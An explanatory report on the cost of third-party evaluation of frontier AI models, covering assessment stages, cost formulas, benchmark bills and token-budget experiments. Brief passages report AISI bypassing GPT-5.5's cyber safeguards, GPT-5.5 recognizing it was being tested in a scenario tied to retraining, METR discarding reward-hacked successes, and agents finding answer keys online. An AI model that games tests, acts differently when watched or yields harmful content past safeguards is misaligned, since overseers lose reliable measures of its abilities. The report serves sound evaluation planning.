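# What it costs to evaluate one frontier AI model, and how many a public agency could afford

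## What assessing one model involves, and three meanings of its cost

Third-party evaluation is the testing of an AI model by an organization other than its developer. It focuses on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available when they are released. Developers test these models too, but they profit from releasing them, so governments want evidence from people with no stake in the results.

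Both government bodies and nonprofits do this work. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before and after release. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) uses CAISSI, which looks like a newer abbreviation. The nonprofit METR measures how long a task an AI system can finish by itself. In the fall of 2026, some outside testers began working inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company, which develops the Claude models, began giving a METR team access like an employee's. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but judged them weaker than what the company's chief executive had promised.

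Evaluators look first for dangerous capabilities: whether a model can break into computer systems, carry out long sequences of actions without supervision, or help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Cyber tests commonly use a "capture the flag" format, in which the model must find a string hidden in a target system, so that software can score the attempt.

They also attack the safeguards against misuse. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes an attack pattern AISI's experts found that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden cyber content across the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. Evaluators also study the model's tendencies, such as a readiness to deceive its testers. Apollo Research, which specializes in this, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high test scores might lead to its retraining or block its release. The model still answered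 correctly, but in 52% of samples Apollo's reviewers found moderate or stronger signs in its recorded reasoning that it recognized this kind of test, which makes the good behavior harder to interpret.

Anyone planning a public agency to evaluate AI models needs to know the cost per model. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, compared the budgets of 20 existing international bodies and estimated that one enforcing AI standards would cost roughly $50 million to $500 million a year. That range is too wide to show how much testing the money would buy. Curl also sketched a fee system in which about 45 companies would each pay about $200,000 for an audit, raising some $10 million a year. The $200,000 is a per-company figure for AI audits in general, based on a US Chamber of Commerce estimate that they can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. If testing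 one frontier model costs $1 million, the same income would cover ten models. It is also unclear who else would pay. Anthropic conceded in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

### The stages of an assessment

OpenAI's playbook uses "evaluation" for a single test and "assessment" for the broader judgment, which can also draw on documents and interviews. Some third-party assessments involve no testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts among them reviews in which outside experts only read the developer's test designs and check whether the tests measure what the developer claims. These reviews take expert time and almost no computing, while an agency that tests models itself has to pay for much more.

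Much of the evaluator's work comes before the model arrives. The evaluator needs a task suite, which is a set of tasks for testing models, and usually a human baseline, which is the recorded time or success of people attempting the same tasks. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, reports that staff also wrote the experimental plan and a draft of the results report, and had both approved, before they began connecting the model. The assessment then runs roughly as follows.

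1. Access. The developer opens a connection to the model, and the evaluator's engineers make it work with their own software. This takes engineering time and security work. AISI wants more than the version the public will get: a version without the usual refusals, the ability to switch safeguards off, and technical discussions with the developer's own testers.

2. Elicitation. Staff search for the settings, tools and prompts that bring out what the model can do. Much of this concerns the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and manages its steps while it works. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long simulated cyberattacks when the scaffold preserved the relevant context as the record of its work grew. Elicitation uses skilled labor and some computing. Careful evaluators do it on practice tasks that they keep apart from the scored ones, because tuning on the scored tasks would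 inflate the result.

3. Runs. The model attempts every task, usually more than once, since its success can vary from one attempt to the next. Each attempt is a run, and a run that reaches its token budget stops there. (A token is a unit of text a few characters long; models read and write in tokens, and companies bill by them.) This stage consumes computing above all, plus engineers' time when something breaks. In a thorough assessment, experts also probe the model by hand, and the evaluator may hold an uplift study, an experiment comparing how well people do a task with the model's help and without it.

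4. Checking. Reviewers look for scores that mislead. A model may have refused the task, found the answer online, or faced a task that nobody could solve. It may also have gained credit through a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking. When METR tested GPT-5.4, the raw scores implied that it could complete, about half the time, tasks that take a human expert roughly 13 hours. After reviewers threw out the successes gained by reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Software can flag suspicious runs, but the main expense here is people reading.

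5. Report. Staff write up the findings, senior researchers check them, and the developer hears the results, ideally before release. This stage is nearly all staff time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the same order and reports that the whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

### Fixed, marginal and average cost

A task suite costs the same to build whether the agency then tests two models or twenty. It is part of the fixed cost, the yearly spending that does not depend on the number of models, as are management, secure computer systems and a core of permanent staff. An agency can't easily avoid this spending by working from one project to the next. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of evaluation in African countries, argues that project grants can produce a good single evaluation but do not sustain the permanent team, dedicated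 computing and multiyear mandate that continued testing requires.

The marginal cost is the extra spending caused by testing one more model. The average cost is the agency's total yearly spending divided by the number of models it tests.

Write B for the yearly budget, F for the fixed cost, m for the marginal cost and N for the number of models. An agency that spends its whole budget has B = F + mN, and so

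N = (B − F) / m

Dividing the budget by N gives the average cost, F/N + m. If there is any fixed cost, the average is higher than the marginal cost, and the gap shrinks as the agency tests more models.

A hypothetical agency has a budget of $20 million, a fixed cost of $14 million and a marginal cost of $0.3 million per model. After the fixed cost it has $6 million left, which pays for 20 models. Its average cost is therefore $1 million per model, more than three times the cost of adding one more. Someone could honestly report either figure as the cost of evaluating a model, depending on whether they divided the agency's budget by the number of models it evaluated or asked its testing team what another model would cost.

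The choice of cost measure matters when the budget changes. With $3 million more, the agency could test ten more models, although dividing that sum by the average cost would give only three. If the original budget were cut by less than a quarter, to $15.5 million, the agency could test only five models, and at $14 million it could test none.

The formula simplifies real accounts by treating every model as equally expensive and drawing a firm line between F and m. In practice, the line depends on how far ahead one looks. Giving another model to a salaried tester with a free month adds nothing to this year's bill, but once all the testers are busy, the next model requires a new hire and the marginal cost jumps. Published budgets also seldom separate F from m. In its costing of a fully funded CAISI, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, allots $24.6 million a year to developing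 tests and standards and $13.7 million to monitoring the field and running tests, but the second sum also pays for research on AI adoption abroad.

### What goes into the marginal cost

The marginal cost has three main parts: inference, staff time and human studies. Inference is the running of a model that is already trained, and its price has nothing to do with what the developer spent on training. To a first approximation,

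inference cost = tasks × runs per task × tokens per run × price per token

Suppose the invented agency uses 200 tasks with 5 runs each, a run takes 10 million tokens on average, and a million tokens cost $5. That makes 1,000 runs and 10 billion tokens, which cost $50,000. Because the factors multiply, doubling both the number of runs and their length would raise the bill to $200,000.

The agency spends the other $250,000 per model on people. If a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, as IFP assumes, that would pay for about 37 weeks of one person's work, provided the agency ran no human study. An uplift study would quickly use up some of that money, because the agency would have to recruit and supervise participants and grade their work. AISI considers such studies too slow to cover every domain of concern.

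This agency could also truthfully report a third figure, its computing bill alone. That would be $50,000 for an assessment with a marginal cost of $300,000 and an average cost of $1 million.

Inference providers charge different prices for the tokens a model reads and the tokens it writes, and an evaluation often uses other models to grade the answers. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of how well models search the web, shows how both affect the bill. In one grading stage, models read 157 million tokens at $1.32 per million and wrote 118 million at $3.96. The written tokens were fewer but accounted for $469 of the stage's $677. Collecting the answers cost an estimated $1,812 and all the grading $1,131, so a budget that counted only the tested models' tokens would have missed more than a third of the total.

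The agency can't control the price per token, which depends on the model it is testing. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) gives cost estimates, at April 2025 prices, of $1,265 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and $9.37 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on the hardest level of GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. The 135-fold difference is due partly to the price per token and partly to how many tokens each model used.

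### Three depths of assessment

"One assessment" can mean a few days of automated testing or a months-long program with human volunteers, and a cost per model means little unless the reader knows which it covers. The labels in the table are this reference's own. The closest precedent is the three tiers in AISI's early account of its work, which AISI described as a pilot and an ideal it had not yet reached.

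| Depth | What it includes | Nearest AISI tier, with AISI's timing |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Automated tests only | Light: a few days for the tests, one to two weeks with quality checks and report |
| Standard | Automated tests with elicitation and expert review | Standard: one to two weeks for the tests |
| Deep | All of the above, with human studies and safeguard testing | Elevated: several weeks for the tests |

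The match is loose because AISI's middle tier already included some work on new ways to attack a model, and its top tier did not require an uplift study.

AISI also intended its tiers to be used in sequence. Every model would get the light tests, and only a worrying or surprising result would lead to the next tier. This lowers the average cost of testing a model. If screening costs s per model, and a share d of models goes on to further testing at an extra cost e, the marginal cost averages s + d × e. With invented figures of $50,000 for screening and $1 million for further testing, sending one model in five onward costs an average of $250,000 per model, compared with $1.05 million if every model gets both.

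The saving depends on the light tests catching the models that need closer testing. AISI rated those tests low in accuracy and had low confidence that they showed the most a model could do. It said that how far one tier's results can stand in for a higher tier's is an open scientific question. If a dangerous model passed screening, the agency would spend very little on it, and the low spending would not reveal that the tests had missed it.

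## Published bills for running benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Some academics and companies that run benchmarks publish their computing costs. These are the most reliable figures on the cost of testing, because most of them come from token counts and price lists. However, they cover only computing, and mostly for tests of general ability.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

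Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL). The models worked as agents, taking many steps with the help of a scaffold. The 21,730 runs used about $40,000 of computing, part of which was covered by credits OpenAI gave the team for testing its models.

The $40,000 covers all nine models, or about $4,400 per model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a cost survey from the EvalEval Coalition of evaluation researchers, lists the figure in a column headed "USD per single evaluation", but describes it in the same row as the total for nine models. On average, one model on one benchmark cost roughly $500, and one run cost $1.84.

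For a frontier model, $4,400 is probably too low. The nine models included cheap ones such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, whereas a public agency would mostly test expensive ones. The team also skipped the most expensive combination it had considered, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a test of using live websites, because it couldn't afford the expected cost of about $20,000. That run would have raised the project's total bill by half. On the other hand, the $4,400 covers more than one pass through the tests for some models, because the team tried several of them at two settings or with two scaffolds.

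### Prices of single benchmarks

The EvalEval survey also lists the cost of running one agent on one benchmark once. The amounts in the table differ in what they include.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Cost of one pass | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixes 50 reported faults in software | $4 to $1,600 | Tokens |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80 to $2,829 | Tokens; the top figure is before discounts for reused text |
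| RE-Bench | Works on seven AI research problems, up to 8 hours each | $140 to $840 | Rented chips only |
| MLE-Bench | Enters 75 machine-learning competitions, 24 hours each | About $5,500 | Chips, $2,700; tokens, the rest |
| PaperBench | Reproduces the results of 20 research papers | About $9,500 | Mainly tokens, $8,000, and grading, $1,320 |

The RE-Bench figure is low because it counts only chip time. Seven problems at 8 hours each, on one to six Nvidia H100 chips, take 56 to 336 chip-hours, which the survey prices at $2.50 an hour. The figure excludes the agent's tokens and the 71 attempts by human experts that METR, which built the benchmark, collected for comparison. MLE-Bench needs 1,800 hours on a cheaper chip at $1.50 an hour. In both benchmarks the agent trains models as part of the task, so lower token prices would reduce only part of the bill.

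The cost of running PaperBench depends heavily on which model grades the attempts. The grader marks each attempt against a detailed list of criteria, which costs $66 per paper with OpenAI's small o3-mini model. With the larger o1, grading would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20, twice the cost of the tested agent's own tokens. OpenAI also made a version that skips running the code and costs about $4,200, because many groups could not afford the full test.

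The MLE-Bench and PaperBench estimates are based on models that OpenAI released in 2024. They show how the costs break down, but not what it would cost to test a model in late 2026.

Running benchmarks could cost this much even before agent benchmarks existed. In 2022, Stanford University researchers published HELM, which tested 30 models on 42 sets of questions and other short text tasks. For models that companies charged to access, the cost per model ranged from $85 for a small OpenAI coding model to $10,926 for J1-Jumbo, from the Israeli company AI21. The whole project cost roughly $100,000, including chip time for models the researchers ran themselves. That is about $3,300 per model, not far below HAL's average, but it covered 42 tests per model, compared with nine in HAL.

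### Why one benchmark can cost a few dollars or thousands

The most expensive run of the GAIA benchmark cost more than 360 times as much as the cheapest. Token prices account for much of the difference. At the September 2025 prices Kapoor and colleagues used, a million tokens of input cost $15 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.10 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a million tokens of output cost $75 and $0.40.

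Cost also depends on the scaffold, which determines how many steps an agent takes and how much text it rereads at each one. Hugging Face cites the Exgentic project, which spent $22,000 running different agent setups on identical tasks and found a 33-fold spread in cost.

More expensive runs often did not score higher. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with a scaffold called Browser-Use cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171 and completed 42%. On GAIA, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model cost $2,828 and got 28.5% of the questions right, while another agent cost $1,686 and got 57.6% right.

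The Online Mind2Web pair differs in both model and scaffold, so the ninefold gap in cost has at least two causes. An evaluator also can't simply pick the cheap scaffold, because Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better with Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. An agency that used SeeAct for everything would save money but underrate the Claude models. To find the better scaffold for a model, it has to pay for some runs with each.

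The third cause is reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning text a model generates before answering. Kapoor and colleagues found that higher effort gave the same or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. That result is less relevant now because "high" effort for the Claude models in the study meant 4,096 tokens of reasoning, a few pages of text, and current models can use far more.

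### What repeated runs add

HAL's $40,000 paid for a single pass through each benchmark, which gives a noisy result. Hugging Face cites τ-bench, a customer-service test, where performance can fall from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight attempts.

For dangerous abilities, evaluators have the opposite worry, since an attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If a model can break into a certain system one time in ten, a single run will most likely fail, but eight runs will include at least one success about 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

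Running each task eight times would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. The cost of evaluating one agent on PaperBench would rise from $9,500 to about $76,000. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so eight times the spending would reduce it by a factor of 2.8 at best. More runs would not reduce the error that comes from having too few tasks.

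An evaluator can repeat some tests more than others. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, asks each of the 3,000 factual questions in its largest test once. It gives a model three attempts at each of 66 command-line tasks and five at each of 40 hard physics problems.

### Bills for current models

Those tests belong to the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into one score. With its current numbers of tasks and repeats, the index takes about 6,250 runs per model. In June 2026, a full run of an earlier version cost $9,940 for Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's new flagship, and $4,970 for Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. About $2,200 of the Fable bill was for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

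For newer models, the company's headline figure is the cost per task. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports $6.24 at maximum reasoning effort for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Multiplying this by 6,250 runs, which gives $39,000, doesn't produce the actual bill because the cost per task is a weighted average. The weights presumably follow each benchmark's share of the index, so a long agent task counts for much more than a short factual question.

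The token counts give a better estimate. Artificial Analysis reports that GPT-6 Astra read 1.68 billion tokens and wrote 54.3 million. At $50 per million, the written tokens cost about $2,700. The cost of the read tokens is less certain because the price varies. An agent sends the record of its work back to the model at every step, and OpenAI charges $1 per million tokens for text it has kept from an earlier step, $10 for ordinary input and $12.50 for text it is storing for reuse. The read tokens therefore cost between $1,680 and $21,000, for a total of about $4,400 to $23,700.

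Neither end of that range is realistic, because agents reuse a lot of text, but a provider has to store the text before an agent can reuse it. If at least half of the input was reused text, the bill was at most about $14,000. These amounts all exclude the cost of the models that grade the answers.

Claude Fable 5.1 had the same basic token prices as GPT-6 Astra and a larger discount for reused text. Yet at its best-scoring setting it cost $10.85 per task on the current index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, and scored 50 against GPT-6 Astra's 57. It wrote about twice as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra. A budget planner using only the price list would have expected Claude Fable 5.1 to be slightly cheaper to test.

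These newer results also show more benefit from reasoning effort than HAL found. GPT-6 Astra scored 43 at low effort, for $1.42 per task, and 57 at maximum effort, for more than four times as much. The gains become irregular near the top. Astra scored 55 at both the third-highest and second-highest settings before gaining two points at the highest, and Fable 5.1 scored one point lower at its highest setting than at the one below. An evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do still has to pay for the high settings, since nobody knows beforehand where the improvement stops.

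The choice of tests can change the cost as much as the choice of model. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1 at $2.72 per task on the previous version of the index, using the model's second-highest effort setting. On the current version, the same model costs $10.85 per task, about four times as much, apparently at the same setting. The company had replaced several tests, and the new ones include some in which agents change real software projects or carry out scientific research tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A change in how the company averages costs may explain part of the rise.

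Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5.2, which costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a fifth less than before. Testing it may not cost a fifth less, because the bill also depends on how many tokens it uses.

### Cheaper abilities and costlier tests

AI keeps getting cheaper, so it might seem that an agency could wait for its testing bill to fall. *The Price of Progress* is the most direct test of that idea. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined token prices from April 2024 to October 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on three benchmarks. Multiplying the two gave the price of running each benchmark on each model. They then fitted this equation:

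log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a few points can represent a large change in ability. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes among models with the same score. If time is measured in years and the logarithms are natural, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

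| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize this as a 5- to 10-fold fall per year. The software result rests on only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility of no fall. That uncertainty matters here because the software benchmark is the one most like an agent evaluation. The table also covers only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The estimates across all models in the data are lower, at 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

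A newer estimate puts the decline at a faster rate. In *The plunging price of thought*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) found that the cost of a given level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked what each new model cost to test, regardless of its score. The cost of running GPQA-Diamond rose over time. The cost of running SWE-bench Verified was nearly flat, growing by a factor of 1.1 a year, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test. The researchers attribute the trend to larger models and longer reasoning. They counted one run per question, so more frequent repeat testing does not explain the rise.

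The price of a given level of AI ability falls sharply from one year to the next, but an agency that tests frontier models gets little of that benefit, because it has to pay the newest model's price for every token the model produces. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis spent $109 testing OpenAI's GPT-4o on seven benchmarks and $2,767 testing o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, on the same seven. The newer model produced about eight times as many tokens, and the rest of the 25-fold increase came mainly from a higher price per token.

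Artificial Analysis found that Claude Fable 5.1 also cost 20% more to test than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut the price of reused text by 75%. The cut saved about $1.40 per task, but the model wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens. In the same comparison, Claude Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Fable 5 and cost about a quarter less per task. Because costs can rise or fall, an agency would do better to keep a reserve for expensive releases than to assume a steady trend.

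Falling prices do help with models below the frontier. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, cost about $0.028 per task on an earlier version of the index. The models that beat it cost $0.40 to $3. An agency could add many such models to its automated tests without raising its computing bill much.

### Costs outside the bills

These benchmarks mostly measure how useful a model is. Kapoor and colleagues left out cybersecurity, and the Artificial Analysis index covers office work, coding, science and general knowledge. A public agency would need tests of dangerous abilities, and some security tests use much larger token budgets.

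The bills also leave out salaries. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that before HAL's software existed, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. At the $350,000 a year that IFP assumes for a technical employee, that week costs about $6,700, more than HAL spent on computing per model, on average, across all nine benchmarks. Staff also have to check whether the results are valid. After running an airline customer-service test, the HAL team discovered that one scaffold contained examples from the test itself, and it had to throw those results out.

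Writing tasks and keeping them private also costs money, and the cost of running a private test does not include what experts were paid to write it. In eight cases HAL's agents found the published answer to a question online, so a public benchmark can measure how well a model searches for the answer key. By Artificial Analysis's own count, private tests and withheld answers now make up 60% of its index.

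These figures also include little elicitation. Artificial Analysis tests all models under the same conditions, which is fair for a ranking but may understate a model's abilities. If an evaluator looks for the best setup by trying ten on a practice set one-fifth the size of the scored suite, those trials cost as much as two full passes. Adding the scored pass brings the total to three times a bill like those published, before any pay for the people running the trials.

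The bills also don't cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, which take skilled people as well as tokens. Safeguards can also affect what a benchmark measures. When Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5, Anthropic's system sent flagged requests to the older Opus 4.8 in about 8% of tasks, mostly scientific questions. The score therefore measures the product the public can use. To learn what Fable 5 itself can do on those questions, an agency would need the kind of access that AISI asks for.

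## Experiments on how much computing a test needs

A larger token budget usually raises both a model's score and the cost of the test, so part of that cost is the evaluator's choice. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) treats a model's ability as a curve of score against token budget. If the curve is still rising when the runs end, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

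Readers often can't tell where on the curve a published score lies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) checked 61 sources of benchmark results, including developers' own reports on their models. Of these, 42 did not report a token budget and 57 did not report a cost limit.

An evaluator can measure the curve of score against token budget with one set of long runs. If a model solves a task after 12 million tokens, it would have failed with a limit of 10 million, so the long runs also give the score at every smaller budget. As METR (2026) points out, this works only if the agent behaves the same way whatever its limit. An agent that knew it had few tokens might plan differently and finish sooner.

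### Cyber tests with larger budgets

AISI ran one of the main experiments with Irregular, a company that tests the cybersecurity abilities of AI models. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026), each let agents run unusually long on some of its private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a step in which the agent acts and sees the result. Both tested models released in November 2025 as well as earlier ones, and both used software that condensed the record of a long run so the agent could keep going.

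All the models did better with more tokens, and the newer ones gained more. AISI and Irregular concluded that recent models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allowed. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

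AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size takes more additional tokens than the last. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 25 points for a 25-fold increase in the budget. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

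Single runs were still cheap, and the large bills come from running many tasks many times. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and less than $60 for the most expensive. The average was probably so far below the maximum because many runs ended before reaching the limit. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy tasks to $20 for most hard ones, with a few approaching $100.

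AISI could not say precisely how much of the improvement in the experiment came from the models and how much from the scaffold. It also had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, but enough to show that they rose.

### An illustrative bill for a security test

AISI also tests models on simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that a run with 100 million tokens costs about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The estimates for two Chinese models are $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

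These figures are enough for a rough bill for testing one model's cyber abilities.

| Part of the test | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | 78 tasks × 10 runs × $10 | $7,800 |
| Simulated network | 10 runs × $85 | $850 |
| Total | | $8,650 |

The bill is illustrative, and AISI has not published one like it. The figure of 78 tasks comes from AISI's July analysis of task length, and the $10 average comes from the March experiment, which used only part of the suite. McFadyen and colleagues list ten runs per task for that experiment. If every short run cost the $60 maximum, the total would be $47,650.

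Newer models may also cost more. GPT-6 Astra's basic token prices are twice those of Opus 4.5 and 4.6. If Astra used the same number of tokens, and the $10 average was based on prices like Opus's, the bill would be about $17,300.

The $8,650 would pay one technical employee for a little over a week at the rate IFP assumes. That sum covers one area of risk and excludes the trial runs needed to find a good scaffold. An agency that tested several areas this way could still spend less on computing than on the staff who ran the tests.

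### Why $12,500 per run was too high

In the spring of 2026, *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Breunig, 2026) put the cost of one attempt at The Last Ones much higher, at $12,500, or $125,000 for ten attempts. The model was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organizations.

In *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, Crosley (2026) repeated Breunig's figure and later explained what was wrong with it. Anthropic charged $125 per million tokens for the text Mythos Preview wrote and $25 per million for the text it read. Breunig's figure of $12,500 is the price of the whole budget of 100 million tokens at the higher rate. If the model had only read, the same budget would have cost $2,500.

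Agents mostly read. In the 60 agent tasks that *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) measured, input made up 99.1% of the tokens. With that split, the bill for Mythos Preview would be about $2,590 before any discount for reused text. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) counts reused input at a tenth of the cost of ordinary input. If nine-tenths of the input qualified for that discount, the run would cost about $580:

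- 89.2 million reused tokens at $2.50 per million: $223
- 9.9 million other input tokens at $25 per million: $248
- 0.9 million written tokens at $125 per million: $113

Crosley made a simpler estimate, multiplying AISI's $85 by five to get $425, because Mythos Preview's list price was five times that of Opus. Both results are rough, since Mythos Preview may have reused a different share of its input. As of October, Crosley had found no published price for a run that completed the network. Still, a few hundred dollars is much more plausible than $12,500.

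Differences in how reused text is counted also make token budgets hard to compare. AISI limits total tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* sets a limit of 5 million tokens but counts reused input at only a tenth, so an agent could process far more than 5 million before it had to stop.

### Where extra tokens help less

The March experiment covered only cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, then tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five public benchmarks in other fields. Each model attempted each of 398 tasks ten times, for 23,880 runs in total. The models received feedback on whether each answer was right in only half of the runs. The team compared scores at its own large budgets with scores at the budgets typical of published results.

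| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

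On the health questions, every model stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when it gets weak feedback or none. That would explain the health result, but McFadyen and colleagues note that the models may instead have lacked the knowledge, or that the scaffold may have suited the task badly.

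The software results are mixed. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro barely improved performance. This fits AISI's remark in March that METR's results cast doubt on continued gains for some software tasks. On TerminalBench, however, all six models were still improving slowly at 10 million tokens.

The table also understates the effect of tokens on the two software benchmarks, because it starts at the top of the typical budget range. In July, AISI reported that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. An agency that already allows 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro has little reason to pay for 30 million, but one that allows 1 million is probably underestimating the model's abilities by a lot.

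The mathematics result is less certain than it looks. It rests on 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

A high token limit adds little to the bill when runs end early. On HealthBench, almost every run ended long before 10 million tokens because the model kept submitting the same answer and the software stopped it. On TerminalBench, about a third of the unsuccessful runs used their whole budget. An agency could therefore set high limits for every test, and the extra spending would fall mainly on tests where the models keep working.

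It can also divide the same number of tokens among several shorter attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, one long attempt succeeded 42% of the time on average, while at least one of ten short attempts succeeded 61% of the time. The gain on FrontierMath was only 3 points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Success in any of ten attempts matters most when someone can tell which attempt worked, which a person asking a medical question usually can't do.

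### Longer tasks and future bills

AISI measures progress in cyber abilities by time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a given chance of completing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) uses an 80% success rate and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI kept this low limit so that it could compare new models with old ones, and acknowledged that the limit makes the results understate what models can do.

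Two months later, AISI estimated that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the time horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. For models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizon was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A government that saw only the results from the smaller budget would underestimate both the models' current abilities and how fast they were improving.

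The 14-hour figure is uncertain. In May, the longest task in the suite took a human 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with just 2.5 million tokens. AISI said then that without the token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The later estimate may therefore depend partly on extrapolation beyond the tasks AISI had.

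Some comparisons need only the smaller token budget. AISI used 2.5 million tokens per attempt to find which older closed models performed about as well as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It found the same matches when it repeated the test with 50 million tokens and more tasks.

Longer tasks also need more tokens. AISI looked at 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and took the fewest tokens that any agent had needed to solve each one. The results roughly follow a power law:

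tokens needed = c × (human time)ᵇ

Here c is a constant and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. When the time a person needs for a task doubles, the tokens needed rise by a factor of between 1.6 and 2. AISI says a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week's work billions.

Those round numbers rise faster than the formula allows. A 40-hour week is 40 times as long as an hour, so the formula gives at most 40 times as many tokens. A week's work would reach a billion tokens only if a one-hour task already took at least 25 million. Individual tasks vary widely around the trend, so the formula is more useful for judging how bills might grow than for pricing a particular task.

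*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) found a similar relationship in a set of mathematical programming problems. For most models the exponent was below 1, so the tokens needed per correct answer grew more slowly than human solving time. The analysis included only problems that a model could solve fairly reliably, so it doesn't show whether the relationship holds for the hardest ones.

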